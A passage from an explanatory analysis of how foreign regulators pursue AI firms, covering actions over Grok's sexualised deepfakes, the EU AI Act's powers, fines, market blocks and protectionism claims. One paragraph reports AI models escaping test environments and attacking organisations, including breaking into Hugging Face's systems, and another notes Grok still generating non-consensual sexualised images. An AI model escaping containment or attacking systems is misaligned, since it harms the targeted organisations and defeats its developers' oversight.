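| India's technology ministry | January 2: gives X 72 hours to act and report back | X blocks about 3,500 posts and deletes more than 600 accounts |
| Ofcom (UK communications regulator) | January 5: contacts X; January 12: opens an investigation | X tightens its age checks; no final decision |
| European Commission | January 8: orders X to keep documents; January 26: opens an investigation | No decision |
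| Indonesia | January 10: blocks Grok | Restores access on conditions on February 1 |
| Malaysia | January 11: blocks Grok | Restores access on January 23 after X adds safeguards |
| California attorney general | January 14: opens an investigation; January 16: demands that xAI stop | No penalty |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | February 3: opens an investigation of X and xAI | No decision |
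| French prosecutors | February 3: search X's Paris office in an investigation begun in 2025 | No judgment |
| Irish DPC | February 17: opens an inquiry into X | No decision |
| US federal agencies | No public investigation of the images | No penalty |

The most important change came on January 14, when xAI limited image editing for all Grok users. *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (Muvija M, 2026) linked the decision to concerns among regulators around the world. California announced its investigation the same day, so it had almost no time to influence the decision. The British investigation and the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia are more likely causes, though the terrible publicity may also have contributed. Foreign pressure probably helped change a product that Americans also use.

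The restrictions didn't fully work. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented.

The speed of the investigations is weaker evidence of their outcome. Ofcom gave X four days to explain itself and opened its case three days later, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. Nine months later it had only just reached the stage of deciding whether X had met its duties. It must still issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before it can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

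Ofcom is investigating X, the platform, but not xAI, the developer of Grok, because Britain's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content but not every chatbot. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X* explains that Ofcom can't investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok as a standalone tool. The privacy regulator's separate case covers both X and xAI, as Figueiredo (2026) reports.

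The European Commission also began with the platform. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports, even though it had built the chatbot into its service. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok, either as part of its service or as a related system. If the Commission agrees, it could punish X for failing to assess the risk, and it would not have to prove who was responsible for each image.

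These delays make it harder to accuse California of sparing xAI. Its investigation had produced no penalty after almost eleven months, but neither had the British or European ones. Federal agencies, by contrast, haven't announced an investigation. On January 12, the day Ofcom opened its case, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. The Pentagon may have wanted Grok for unrelated reasons, and platforms had no federal duty to remove such images until May. Even so, federal officials had less reason than foreign ones to confront the company.

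### The EU's powers over AI models

The Digital Services Act lets the European Commission act against platforms. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has also let it act directly against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it.

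All these developers must document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, with some exceptions for open models. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. A developer from outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there, whom the Commission can contact, but the developer may still have no assets in the EU to seize.

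The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. That percentage is about eleven days of revenue, compared with roughly fifteen under the GDPR. An order to withdraw a model from the whole EU would cost a leading developer far more.

The first test concerns the models that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October, the same month the FTC sent them its own demands.

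Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, but it had not done so by December 6. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The decision could slip to January.

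Both companies could argue that the AI Act doesn't cover the incidents, because both occurred during tests and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the law reaches. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has also asked whether the models attacked any organisation based in the EU. Such an attack would make it easier to justify a European regulator's involvement.

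The foreign regulator has so far been no tougher than the home regulator in this case. Both are still collecting information, and both have to apply laws that are poorly suited to the incidents.

### Offices, revenue and blocks

Foreign fines work best on companies with something to lose in the regulator's territory. The European Commission fined X, which has an Irish subsidiary, €120 million in December 2025 over matters unrelated to Grok, including misleading verification badges. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals to correct the violations, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Clearview, which had no European office, ignored similar orders.

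When a regulator can't collect a fine, it can often still block the service. This threat is stronger when the market is worth more to the developer. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year, 1% of it in one small country, and complying with that country's law would cost $15 million a year. The developer would save $5 million a year by leaving. If the whole EU applied the same rule and supplied 20% of the developer's revenue, leaving would cost $200 million a year, and the developer would comply. Small countries therefore gain a lot of leverage by acting together.

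Blocking a model also hurts its users. Malaysia could block Grok for twelve days without much harm, but a government that blocked a model many of its hospitals and companies relied on would soon face complaints from them. As businesses come to depend on foreign models, the threat of a block may become harder to carry out.

### Is foreign enforcement protectionist?

American officials often describe European fines as a way to tax successful American companies. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum against "overseas extortion" that threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes. The objection has some force because Europe has few leading developers, so strict rules for powerful models fall mostly on foreign companies. European governments have also tried to protect their own developers. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy pushed for the AI Act to rely on codes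 of conduct for general-purpose models, partly to help start-ups such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

The cases themselves fit protectionism less well. European regulators weren't protecting a local rival when they acted against Clearview for copying people's faces, and neither was Indonesia when it blocked Grok. European regulators have pursued Chinese companies as well as American ones, and European courts have sometimes ruled for foreign companies. Days before the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault, although the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

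The complaint that Europe does too little would also be an odd one to make about a protectionist regulator. Vergnolle warns that European regulators face intense American pressure to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* argues that foreign governments can make enforcement "more expensive than forbearance". Despite this pressure, the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 over its search engine and app store. But a regulator without a national champion still has exporters to protect from American tariffs, so it too may choose not to enforce the rules.

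A fairer test of protectionism would be to compare how the AI Office treats Mistral and a foreign developer when both break the same rule. By early December 2026, the Office had held its powers for only four months and had not fined anyone.
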